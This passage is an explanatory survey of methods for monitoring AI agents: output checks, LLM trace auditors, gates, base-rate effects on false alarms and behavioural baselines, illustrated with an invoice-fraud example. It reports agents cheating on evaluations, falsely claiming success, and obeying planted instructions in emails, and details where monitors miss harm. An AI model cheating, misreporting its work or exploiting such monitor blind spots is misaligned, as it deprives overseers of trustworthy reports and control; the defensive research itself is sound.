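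METR found the cheating but still could not tell how well the model would have done if it had worked honestly. Counting a cheating run as a failure may be too harsh, because it assumes that the model could not have solved the task properly. Discarding such runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval around the 71-hour estimate is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. All three also depend on detection, because undetected cheating still counts as success, even in the 11.3-hour estimate.

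OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When two labels disagree

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) judged both the final state of each run and the steps the agent took to reach it. In its 356 workplace tasks, an agent uses a real command line, browser and file system inside an isolated environment. Simulated colleagues sometimes ask it to do things it should refuse. In one task, a recently dismissed employee asks the agent to open up a company's code repository so he can keep working on it.

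After each run, a script checks the final state for a specific harm, such as a deleted file or a leaked document, and labels the run safe or unsafe. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the trace and assigns one of four labels: the agent never reached the risky part of the task, behaved safely, attempted the unsafe action, or completed it. The model is also given a description of the unsafe behaviour to look for, which a monitor in ordinary use would often lack.

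Among runs that reached the risky part, Vijayvargiya and colleagues report disagreement of between 5.7 and 15 per cent, depending on the agent's model. But they count only runs that the judge labelled safe and the script labelled unsafe. The opposite case can be worked out from their other figures. If $J$ is the share of runs that the judge labelled unsafe, $S$ the share that the script labelled unsafe, and $d$ the reported disagreement, then the share that only the judge labelled unsafe is:

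$$b = J - S + d$$

This holds because $J$ and $S$ each include the runs that both methods labelled unsafe, so those runs cancel out. The table applies the formula to four of the seven models.

| Agent's model | Judge: unsafe ($J$) | Script: unsafe ($S$) | Only script: unsafe ($d$) | Only judge: unsafe ($b$) | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 30% |
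| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 5.7% | 38.9% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 6.6% | 47.0% | 54% |

The judge and the script labelled the same share of Claude Sonnet 4's runs unsafe, but they gave different labels to nearly a third of the runs, which the overall rates don't show.

The script can miss harm that doesn't change the final state. If an agent tries to delete a protected file and fails, the file is still there and the script labels the run safe. The script also cannot recognise harmful content in a message. The judge often missed small changes in tasks involving security settings or passwords, and it underestimated the danger of agents that carried out an unsafe request with their tools without ever agreeing to it in words.

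Both methods probably missed a good deal. Two people read a sample of 100 runs by GPT-4o and judged 71.7 per cent of them unsafe, agreeing with each other 94 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 judged 35.9 per cent unsafe. Much of the gap came from runs in which the judge saw a tool error and wrongly concluded that the agent had never reached the risky part. GPT-4.1 is an old model and a newer one may read traces better, but this result is a good reason not to assume that a judge's labels are correct.

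The disagreement also affects later research that uses these runs. Zhang and colleagues took the published runs of four models and kept only the 303 that both methods labelled safe, or that the script labelled unsafe and the judge labelled as completed harm. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the disputed cases, which are probably also harder for a monitor.

### Joining tool calls to their effects

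A judge could avoid some of these mistakes if the trace showed what each tool call did to the computer. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a security test built around this idea. Each of its 496 basic tasks runs in an isolated container that can record the programs started, files changed and network connections made. AgentCanary attaches these events to the tool call that caused them, whereas AgentSpy's system-level log is separate from the agent's own trace.

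Li and colleagues argue that an agent's reply doesn't show what the agent did, and that a tool call alone shows neither the reasoning before it nor its effect. A safeguard may block an alarming call before it does any damage, while a routine call may start a harmful program. In the invoice example, a judge could connect the call that started the helper script to the files the script opened and the website it contacted, but the system events would not show the changed bank account.

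Some of the worst results came from tasks where the harm occurred below the level of the tool call. Across twelve models, an average of 62 per cent of runs ended unsafely when the agent used an add-on whose hidden code did damage, compared with 9 per cent when an attacker had planted instructions in material such as emails and web pages. This supports recording system-level effects, although Li and colleagues did not measure how much worse a judge would do without the attached events.

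Li and colleagues score safety of outcome separately from awareness, meaning whether the agent recognised the risk and responded properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 out of 100 for outcome against planted instructions, but below 25 for awareness. An output check would count these runs as successes. They call such safety brittle because a slightly different attack might work on an agent that never noticed the first one. That is plausible, but an agent may also recognise a planted instruction and ignore it without comment, and the trace might then look much the same.

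The choice of judge is another reason for caution. Claude Opus 4.6 graded every run, including its own, and came first with 83.9 points out of 100, 14 ahead of the next model. Li and colleagues chose it because its judgements were the most stable and the closest to those of humans in a small pilot.

### Where output checking does better

Checking an output usually takes much less computation than inspecting a trace. A script that examines the final state runs once and needs no language model. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model examine every action, it used an average of 47,800 tokens per run. But the script takes work to write, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues often needed several attempts before theirs covered the different ways agents caused harm.

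Checking the output is also less intrusive. To check the payments, an auditor at the company needs the bank statement and the supplier register, while the full trace may include everything the agent read in the mailbox.

Output checks tolerate unusual but valid paths. AI Engineer points out that a test that requires one tool, then another, then a particular decision can reject a faster correct solution. A rule that the accounts agent must search the mailbox would fail a run that found the same invoices in the accounting system. Trace rules are therefore safer when they specify what an agent must never do rather than the route it should take. Output checks can also reject good solutions if they define success too narrowly. Anthropic describes a run that failed its evaluation as written, although the agent had found a better solution for the user.

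Finally, an output check can verify whether the effects reported in a trace actually occurred. For example, a payment service may accept a transfer that the bank rejects the next morning. The trace would still show four successful calls, but the bank statement would show three payments. Similarly, the script in OpenAgentSafety found leaked documents after the judge had labelled the run safe.

For the invoice run, the easiest check that works is to compare the paid accounts with the register. This doesn't require a trace, but the company has to think of it before the first fraudulent notice arrives. Reading traces is most useful for problems that nobody anticipated, though a person or an automated system has to read them.

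## Using language models to read traces

An auditor is a language model that reads a trace and judges whether the agent's behaviour is acceptable. It can catch a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a payment that matches the wording of an instruction but defeats its purpose. But it takes far more computation than a rule, it sometimes flags harmless work, and its judgement depends heavily on which parts of the trace it receives.

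### What an auditor reads

The auditor that Zhang and colleagues built examines one pending action at a time. It receives the task description, up to a fixed number $K$ of the agent's most recent records, and a description of any rule the action triggered. The system passes on the agent's commands, messages and reasoning in full but shortens ordinary tool output such as web pages and command logs.

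Both limits could matter for the accounts agent. If the new bank details come at the end of a long attachment, the shortened version may leave them out. If the agent opened the attachment more than $K$ records before paying, the auditor gets the account number but not where it came from.

Other auditors receive less information. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes a monitor that sends each message or tool call to a small model, GPT-5 Nano, without any history. In the invoice run, this monitor would see a payment of a permitted amount and have nothing to compare the account with. AlignmentCheck, a published auditor from Meta's LlamaFirewall project, sees the user's request and the agent's actions so far, but no tool responses. This prevents an attacker from addressing the auditor through a planted document, but also prevents the auditor from reading the notice.

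*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much a language model's ability to detect faults depends on which parts of a run it receives. Mohammadi simulated a customer-support desk with a scripted agent that makes no mistakes, then introduced one fault into each of 300 runs. In 200 of these runs, the fault, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check, left the agent's reply unchanged. A language model that received only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these 200 runs, depending on the type of fault. But it flagged the corresponding clean runs just as often, so it had not detected the faults. The same model flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 clean runs when it received every step and instructions to check each one.

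The instructions also affected the results. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points. When it was checking steps, it often missed problems in the reply. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies, and the model flagged one of the promises every time but the other three in only one of 42 runs. A smaller model flagged every clean run. These were short runs with artificial faults, so the perfect score on steps is unlikely to carry over to real work.

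An agent's account of its work can also mislead an auditor. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined runs in which agents claimed success although the final state showed failure. On one of its two benchmarks, language-model judges appeared to rely on confident closing words instead of checking whether anything had changed. An auditor should therefore receive tool responses or system events that can contradict the agent's report.

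### From single verdicts to a verdict on the run

An auditor that examines each action separately returns many verdicts, so the operator needs a rule for combining them. Zhang and colleagues' auditor labels each action benign, suspicious or malicious and cites the records behind its judgement. The system flags a run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones. It then blocks the pending action, terminates the agent and keeps the auditor's explanation as an incident report.

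Suppose the auditor finds each of the four invoice payments suspicious, because the account is new and the agent never checked it. The first two payments go through, but the third suspicious verdict flags the run, and the system blocks the third payment. A single malicious verdict on the first payment would have prevented all four, but an auditor that gives such verdicts readily will also stop many legitimate runs.

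AlignmentCheck flags a run if any step looks wrong, so a long run has many chances to produce a false alarm. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, found the same problem with a detector that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. He set the threshold so that the detector flagged 5 per cent of harmless model calls, but halting at the first alarm would still have stopped most harmless runs. Adding a second check of the text did not solve the problem.

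A model's verdict also has to reach the person or system that makes the decision. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the automatic release check failed none of the conversations. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model that judged them wrote 114 notes about problems with the order or its confirmation. But its scoring form had only three categories, so it filed 113 of those notes under "brand voice", and the release check never read the scores.

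### Before an action, after a step or after the run

Reviewing an action before the agent takes it can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for each verdict. The auditor also has to decide without knowing what the agent will do next. It can't tell, for example, whether the accounts agent would have mentioned the new account in its report.

Reviewing each step after it has taken effect can stop the run from continuing but can't prevent that step. *Learn then Bet* (2026) uses this kind of review to interrupt runs that seem likely to fail. Its monitor learns readable rules from complete runs and applies them to unfinished traces. On a set of programming tasks, the monitor saved about 34 per cent of the tokens, with a false-positive rate of about 14 per cent. The share of delivered solutions that were correct rose only from 18 to 22 per cent, so the main benefit was the saving in tokens.

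Review after the run gives the auditor the complete trace and causes no delay, but it can only help people repair the damage or prevent a repeat. It also lets the auditor compare runs. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some failures become visible only when someone analyses several traces together.

These timings suit different actions. A payment or a deletion justifies a wait, while a mailbox search usually doesn't. An operator who wants risky actions reviewed before they run therefore needs a quick way to identify them.

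### A gate in front of the auditor

A gate is a filter that uses little compute to select which actions an auditor examines. The gate in Zhang and colleagues' system is an ordinary program that applies the single-event and sequence rules described earlier. For example, a sequence rule might select a destructive command that follows a colleague's request. A gate rule can be fairly broad, unlike a rule that blocks actions, because a false match leads only to one unnecessary audit.

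The researchers illustrate the system with a simulated security team of four agents. An attacker sends a phishing email and claims that its instructions come from a "trusted relay". The first agent, which sorts incoming alerts, passes the claim on. Because each agent trusts the one before it, the threat-intelligence agent then adds the sender to the list of approved addresses, another agent releases the quarantined mail, and the team reports the attack as resolved.

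With monitoring, the gate skips most of the first agent's routine work but selects the change to the approved list for audit, which it can do without recognising the phishing email. The auditor traces the change back to the email's instructions. The system then blocks the change and isolates the threat-intelligence agent before anyone releases the mail.

Nobody wrote the final gate rules by hand. The system started with one rule, which sent every action that could change something or send information out to the auditor, and a general set of audit instructions. A language model then read examples of missed harmful runs and false alarms and proposed changes to both. The system accepted a change only if it increased this score:

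$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} - \lambda \cdot \frac{C}{C_0}$$

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, $C$ is the average number of tokens that auditing uses per run, and $C_0$ is the starting configuration's average. The weight $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 0.1, determines how much token use affects the score. On the 80 runs used for tuning, the starting configuration scored $0.475 - 0.050 - 0.1 = 0.325$. After five rounds, the true-positive rate was 95 per cent, the false-positive rate was 7.5 per cent, and average token use had fallen from 34,300 to 15,700. The score was then $0.950 - 0.075 - 0.1 \times 15.7/34.3$, or about 0.829.

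$J$ gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. This is reasonable if half the runs are harmful, as in the tuning set, but not if harm is rare. Suppose a change raises the detection rate by 10 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 9, with no change in cost. $J$ goes up, so the system accepts the change. In 100,000 runs of which 100 are harmful, the operator would gain 10 correct flags and about 9,000 false ones. An operator who expects harm to be rare should give false alarms much more weight.

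### What the gate saved and what it missed

The main test used 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, 81 of them harmful, on 72 tasks held out from the tuning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the auditor throughout.

| Configuration | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
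| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate used 69 per cent fewer tokens than auditing every action. It caught 59 harmful runs instead of 66, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 68 harmless runs instead of 8. The system tuned the gate rules and the audit instructions together, so the test can't separate their effects on the improvement over the untuned gate.

The false-positive rate is the least certain of these results. On a separate validation set of 74 runs, the same tuned system wrongly flagged 8 of 33 harmless runs, or 24.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to harmless runs that repeatedly received "suspicious" verdicts. We would expect the validation set to be the easier of the two, since 32 of its 51 tasks also appeared in the tuning set. The combined rate for the two sets is 12 out of 101, or about 12 per cent.

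The gated system missed ten harmful runs that the full audit caught. In five of them, the gate skipped the action that mattered. The skipped actions were the browser clicks and the Python call described earlier, an upgrade of a software component, and a final report that no rule covered. In the other five, the auditor examined the relevant actions but gave milder verdicts or too few suspicious ones. A better gate could therefore have prevented at most half of these misses. The figures also imply that the gated system caught three harmful runs that the full audit missed, and that both missed another 12.

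The full audit caught more harmful runs than the tuned gate because of the rule that three suspicious verdicts flag a run. If only a malicious verdict could flag a run, the full audit would have caught 61.7 per cent of harmful runs and the tuned gate 63.0 per cent. The full audit examines every action, so it has more chances to reach three suspicious verdicts. This helps it catch harm that builds up gradually, but also makes it more likely to flag long, harmless runs. On the validation set, the rule added two correct flags and five false ones to the gated system's results.

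Some detections didn't involve a judgement by the auditor. Anthropic's safety filters refused 15 of the gated system's 347 audit requests, mostly because the traces contained harmful material. One refused task was to take screenshots "silently" every few seconds, and the filter accepted the request once the researchers removed that word. They treated every refusal as a flag, and 14 of the 59 detections depended entirely on this. Without those 14, the true-positive rate would be at least 55.6 per cent. The exact figure is unknown because auditing stopped at the refusal, and the auditor might have flagged a later action.

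Flagging refused audits is safer than letting the runs continue unexamined. But this policy may work less well for a security company, whose harmless traces are full of descriptions of attacks. Operators should count refusals separately so that they know how often the auditor has read the trace.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two simulated groups of agents, in which an attacker tried to obtain a secret key or destroy a data store. The gated system caught all ten attacks in each group and raised no false alarms in ten harmless runs of each, while using over 80 per cent fewer tokens than a full audit. But in the harmless runs, the gate triggered only once in the first group and never in the second, so the auditor had almost no chance to raise a false alarm. These runs are therefore weak evidence of how the system would treat honest work that involves sensitive actions.

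### When harm is rare

Over half of the runs in the main test were harmful. For a different share of harmful runs $\pi$, the precision follows from the two error rates:

$$\mathrm{Precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful and a company runs its agents 100,000 times. Of the 100 harmful runs, the tuned gate and auditor would flag about 73. They would also flag 5.9 per cent of the 99,900 harmless runs, or about 5,900, so only about 1.2 per cent of the flags would be correct. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each flag, they would need about 500 hours. The system as designed terminates every flagged agent, so it would stop about 5,900 harmless runs.

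These numbers are only an illustration, because the false-positive rate is based on 4 errors in 68 harmless runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14 per cent, even if the company's runs resembled those in the test. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters when the true-positive rate is held at 72.8 per cent.

| Assumed false-positive rate | False flags in 100,000 runs | Share of flags that are right |
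|---|---|---|
| 2% (low end of the plausible range) | 2,000 | 3.5% |
| 5.9% (measured on the test set) | 5,900 | 1.2% |
| 14% (high end of the plausible range) | 14,000 | 0.5% |
| 24.2% (measured on the validation set) | 24,200 | 0.3% |

Real traffic will also differ from the test. OpenAgentSafety's tasks deliberately put agents in risky situations, so ordinary work might cause fewer false alarms. But real traffic will include cases as unclear as the disputed runs that the researchers left out.

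For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.07 per cent, or one harmless run in 1,400. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a tester would need over 4,000 harmless runs with no false alarms. Mohammadi found no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that result is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 3.6 per cent. He calculates that if 5 per cent of runs contained faults, anywhere between 55 and 100 per cent of flags could be right.

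The problem is much older than AI agents. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that software for detecting intruders on computer networks needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful, according to Erbacher (*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, 2022). Some newer tests of monitors take the problem into account, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026) scores monitors with the formula above. But Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of trace detectors and found that none varied the share of attacks. In test sets that mixed harmful and harmless traces, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the traces.

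They also tested AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, where it reached an AUROC of 0.930. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B and the auditor's published rule for flagging runs, precision would be only 9.6 per cent if 2 per cent of runs contained a successful attack. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows how much a detector's precision depends on the share of runs that fail. The detector's precision was at least 97 per cent on a set of runs in which 87 per cent had failed, but the paper calculates that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates.

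A monitor with low precision can still be useful if the response to a flag causes little disruption. In the invoice example, asking the user to confirm a new account takes a minute, while terminating the agent leaves the suppliers unpaid.

### Fewer misses or fewer false alarms

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better instructions reduce false alarms. It used 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable response to the same task, so a monitor can't score well just by flagging tasks that sound dangerous. The unacceptable responses include unsafe code, answers that give in to a user's mistaken opinion, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in the task or its scoring.

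Across 22 models, those that missed fewer bad responses tended to flag more acceptable ones. The two error rates had a moderate correlation of −0.54, so some models were better than others on both.

The researchers compared three sets of instructions. The first required only a yes-or-no verdict, the second also required quotations as evidence, and the third included a few labelled examples. Each cell gives the share of bad responses missed, then the share of acceptable responses flagged.

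| Monitor | Verdict only | With evidence | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

Asking for evidence reduced misses in all four models, but in three of them it increased false alarms by more than it reduced misses. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking for quotations encourages a monitor to read too much into alarming phrases. The fourth model, Qwen3-14B, improved on both measures, so the trade-off does not always occur. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and the benchmark consists of answers, code and reasoning rather than long records of tool use, so current auditors may have quite different error rates.

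Training a monitor helped mainly with the kind of misbehaviour it was trained on. Qwen3-4B, a small model, missed 59 per cent of the unsafe programs in the test before it was trained on examples of insecure code, and none afterwards. But after that training it missed 86 per cent of the specification gaming in programming tasks. When trained on all the available data, it missed 70 per cent of specification gaming, which was still more than the 49 per cent it missed before any training.

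### Finding the first faulty step

A flag is easier to check if it shows where the run went wrong. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether a run is normal and, if not, to identify the first faulty step. The faults in their study are mostly failures of competence, such as using the wrong tool, looping pointlessly or continuing to work after the task is finished. The researchers did not train the model to detect attacks.

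Such training needs many faulty runs labelled with the exact position of the fault, and labelling them by hand would be slow. The researchers instead created them from successful runs. They picked a step, usually near the middle, and introduced an error there, for example by replacing sound reasoning with a mistake, so they already knew the correct label. A language model then wrote the rest of the run as if the error had happened. This produced 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with its original. People who reviewed a sample of 500 agreed with the labelled position of the fault in 94.5 per cent of cases.

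TrajAD is a version of Qwen3-4B trained on this data. The researchers compared it with four models that had not been trained on the data, using a strict measure of localisation in which a model must identify the exact step and give a roughly matching description of the error.

| Model | Faulty-run detection (macro-F1) | Step and description correct |
|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.4% | 5.5% |
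| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 30.7% | 3.3% |

Macro-F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, calculated separately for normal and faulty runs and then averaged. The training clearly helped these small models, especially with locating errors. Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models can't locate errors whatever their size, but they tested none with more than 8 billion parameters, so their result is weak evidence about an auditor such as Claude Sonnet 5.5.

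The faulty runs raise another doubt, because a language model wrote everything after the error in each one, while the researchers left the normal runs unchanged. TrajAD may partly have learned to detect the change of writer. On tasks in simulated physical environments, a type absent from its training, it located 38 per cent of errors, compared with 11 per cent for the untrained model. But the researchers had made those runs in the same way, so this test can't show how much TrajAD relies on the change of writer.

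Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one collection of synthetic traces, and none did better than chance on recorded runs from AgentDojo. One of the detectors reached an AUROC of 0.996 when it was both trained and tested on AgentDojo runs. AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either collection, did far better than chance on AgentDojo. Operators who train a specialised auditor should therefore test it on their own traces, including some in which the agent made honest mistakes that nobody planted.

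TrajAD examines the unfinished trace at fixed intervals. If it finds a fault at step 12, the agent returns to its state after step 11 and tries again instead of starting over. Going back works for a calculation or a draft, but not for a payment that has already left the account. An operator would have to schedule a check before each action that the agent can't undo.

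## Learning what an agent normally does

An auditor judges a run by general standards and usually lacks information about the particular agent, such as whether it pays the same account every month. A behavioural baseline, which is a model of what one agent normally does, provides this information. Software builds the baseline from the agent's past traces and compares new activity with it.

### From people to machines

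Security teams used baselines long before AI agents existed. The technique, known as user behaviour analytics, began in marketing, where companies profiled their customers. In the 1990s the research institute SRI built NIDES, an intrusion detector that learned a profile for each user, group, remote computer and the system as a whole, and flagged significant deviations. Other researchers profiled programs by the short sequences of system calls they normally made. Products that cover machines as well as people are called user and entity behaviour analytics, or UEBA.

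A simple profile stores the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of some quantity, such as the number of files a person opens in a day. A new value $x$ then gets the score:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If an employee opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, a day with 90 files is 5 standard deviations above the mean and worth checking. This method works badly for an agent whose workload depends on the task. Suppose an agent opens 5 files in each of four runs and 980 in a fifth, where its task is to index an archive. The mean is 200 and the standard deviation is 390. If the agent later opens 1,000 files that it doesn't need, that run is only about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, below a typical alert threshold of 3.

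Steady volume is one of several assumptions that fail for agents. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* (2026), Findlay Whitelaw of Exabeam, which sells behavioural analytics, writes that people mostly keep regular hours, use a stable set of applications and do work that fits their role. An agent may legitimately work at 3 a.m. and contact dozens of services within seconds. It may also act on behalf of several people, or gain new permissions while keeping the same name. Whitelaw therefore recommends comparing each agent with its own past behaviour. She also calls the existing tools for monitoring people very effective, which is a vendor's claim rather than a measured result.

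*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents are in some respects more predictable than people because they work toward programmed objectives. AgentSpy provides some evidence for this, since its repeated runs of the same task usually resembled each other more than they resembled runs of another task. Huang and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell an agent that has legitimately adapted from one that an attacker has compromised.

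### What to measure instead

Features that describe how an agent does its work replace office hours and daily totals. The table applies five of these features to the accounts agent, assuming it has paid this supplier for a year.

| Feature | What the baseline learns | The invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool order | Which calls usually follow which | Normal, if the agent often opens attachments before paying |
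| Arguments | Usual amounts, accounts and file names | Normal amounts, new account |
| Data flow | Where the values in a call usually come from | Account number from an attachment instead of the supplier register |
| Destinations | Usual websites, services and recipients | Usual payment service, new recipient |
| Retries | How often calls fail and what the agent does next | No failed calls |

Retries matter more when an agent normally stops after a tool refuses a request. A run in which it tries four other ways to do the same thing is then unusual, even if none of them succeeds.

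Data flow would be the most informative feature here, but it is hard to extract automatically. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) links two calls if the later call's arguments contain the first 50 characters of the earlier call's response, or one of its first five words if that word is longer than four characters. The method skips responses of more than 1,000 characters. In the invoice run, it would probably miss the link between the notice and the payments, because a letter about a change of bank rarely opens with the account number.

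Tool order is easier to learn. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) turns past traces into a finite state machine, which is a set of states and the permitted moves between them. Each state represents the agent's most recent activity, and one extra state represents the start, so a machine for an accounts agent with three tools would have four states. The machines stay small because the traces contain only 6 to 42 kinds of activity.

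Such a machine would accept the invoice run if a payment had ever followed an opened attachment in the runs it learned from. It also keeps no record of anything before the latest step, so it can't require that the agent looked up the supplier two steps earlier.

### How TraceAegis learns a workflow

TraceAegis, which Liu and colleagues built to detect anomalies from tool calls alone, keeps more of the order and adds a check of the content. It starts by giving each tool a level. A tool's first estimate is the earliest position at which it appears in any past run:

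$$L(v) = \min_{p \,\ni\, v} \mathrm{pos}_p(v)$$

Here $v$ is a tool, $p$ is a past run that used it, and $\mathrm{pos}_p(v)$ is the tool's first position in that run. The program then reduces these numbers further until no run skips a level or returns to an earlier one.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. Its first tool lists symptom keywords and its second recommends departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the agent might then call the orthopaedics tool before the psychiatry tool in one run and after it in another. Each tool comes third in one run, so TraceAegis assigns both to level 3 and treats their order as unimportant.

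TraceAegis next splits each run into execution units, each with one tool from every level. The patient's run becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry. This keeps the symptoms for one department out of the rule for the other.

Suppose the accounts agent has always searched the mailbox, opened an attachment and then paid. The three tools get levels 1, 2 and 3, and the invoice run splits into four identical units:

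```
search_mailbox → open_attachment → send_payment
```

The structural check flags a run if any of its units has never appeared before. This unit has appeared before, so the invoice run passes. If the agent had always consulted the supplier register in earlier runs instead of opening an attachment, the check would flag this run, but it would also flag an honest run with an attachment.

The semantic check, which comes next, uses rules learned from past units. During learning, a language model reads each unit and writes a rule stating what the agent did and the conditions under which it made each tool call. The model then merges the rules for units that call the same tools in the same order. For example, one past unit may link knee pain to orthopaedics and another may link arm pain to it, so the merged rule accepts either symptom. For the accounts agent, the payment step might have the conditions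 "amount up to 5,000 euros" and "account ending in 4417".

A language model then compares each new unit with the merged rule, one set of conditions at a time. Under its instructions, two sets match if they share at least one similar item, even if other items are extra or missing. The amounts in the invoice run fit the rule, so the payment step could pass even though the account ends in 9020. If the rule had mentioned only the account, the model might have caught the change. Whether TraceAegis detects the fraud could therefore depend on how a language model happened to phrase a condition. An operator who adopts such a system should require exact matches for account numbers and similar identifiers.

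### How well it worked

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on one that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. In half of the abnormal traces, the agent calls tools in an order that doesn't occur in normal work. In the other half, the order is normal but the content is wrong, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

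They report F1, which combines precision and the true-positive rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{Precision} \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{Precision} + \mathrm{TPR}}$$

The best scores were 0.96 for the hospital agent and just under 0.94 for the purchasing agent. (The paper's introduction gives 0.93 and 0.96, apparently with the two scenarios swapped.) Liu and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, but these can be calculated if the test set had 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces, which fits their other figures. The table shows results for three of the five language models they tried.

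| Agent and language model | F1 | New order caught | Wrong content caught | False-positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.965 | 141 of 150 | 148 of 150 | 3% |
| Hospital, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.948 | 142 of 150 | 149 of 150 | 8% |
| Hospital, Gemma-3-27B | 0.814 | 143 of 150 | 137 of 150 | 36% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.932 | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 | 7% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.936 | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 | 6% |
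| Purchasing, Gemma-3-27B | 0.739 | 150 of 150 | 64 of 150 | 22% |

The learned workflow helped. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B caught only 13 of the 150 purchasing traces with wrong content. Splitting runs into units mattered most. When the researchers removed that step, F1 for the hospital agent fell from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B, and from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3.

The test was favourable to TraceAegis, though. Both agents follow a fixed workflow, and the first kind of anomaly is by definition an order of calls that the structural check has not seen. Normal hospital traces also average 4.67 calls, while those with a new order average 3.41 and those with wrong content 6.63. A program that only counted calls might have separated some of them, but Liu and colleagues compared TraceAegis only with language models. The wrong content was also wrong in meaning, which a language model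 can recognise, but it could not tell from meaning which of two bank account numbers belongs to the supplier. When harm is rare, even a false-positive rate of 3 per cent would make most flags false.

Liu and colleagues also report 94.3 per cent accuracy in a technology company's internal attack exercise. This figure is a true-positive rate, not accuracy, because it is the share of planted changes to the order of steps that TraceAegis detected (132 of 140). They give no false-positive rate for the exercise. They don't name the company, and several of them work for the Chinese payments firm Ant Group, so the figure is best treated as a company's claim about its own system.

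### When a new run undoes an old rule

The way TraceAegis assigns levels contradicts its assumption that new data can add relations between tools but never invalidate those already learned. If the assumption held, an operator could keep adding runs without losing any relations.

In the accounts agent example, the tools for searching the mailbox, opening an attachment and making a payment are at levels 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a supplier writes the invoice in the body of an email, so the agent searches the mailbox and pays without opening an attachment. The payment tool is now used second, so its level falls from 3 to 2, the same level as opening an attachment. TraceAegis had learned that opening an attachment leads to a payment, but that relation requires the two tools to be on adjacent levels, so a single legitimate run has removed it.

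The execution units change as well. The old workflow now splits into "search, then open" and "search, then pay". A run where the agent pays before opening the attachment would now pass the structural check, though it would have failed the day before. The payment rule no longer includes any condition from the attachment, the source of the fraudulent number.

Levels can only fall as runs accumulate, so the baseline tends to become flatter and more permissive. An operator can limit this by learning separate baselines for distinct tasks, such as paying from an attachment and paying from an email, but someone still has to decide which task each run belongs to.

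A baseline that never drops old behaviour also has a practical problem. If a company starts requiring the agent to consult the register before paying, payments made without consulting it should stop counting as normal. But if the software keeps everything it has learned, it will still treat them as normal, however many new runs are added.

### What the contents of a call add

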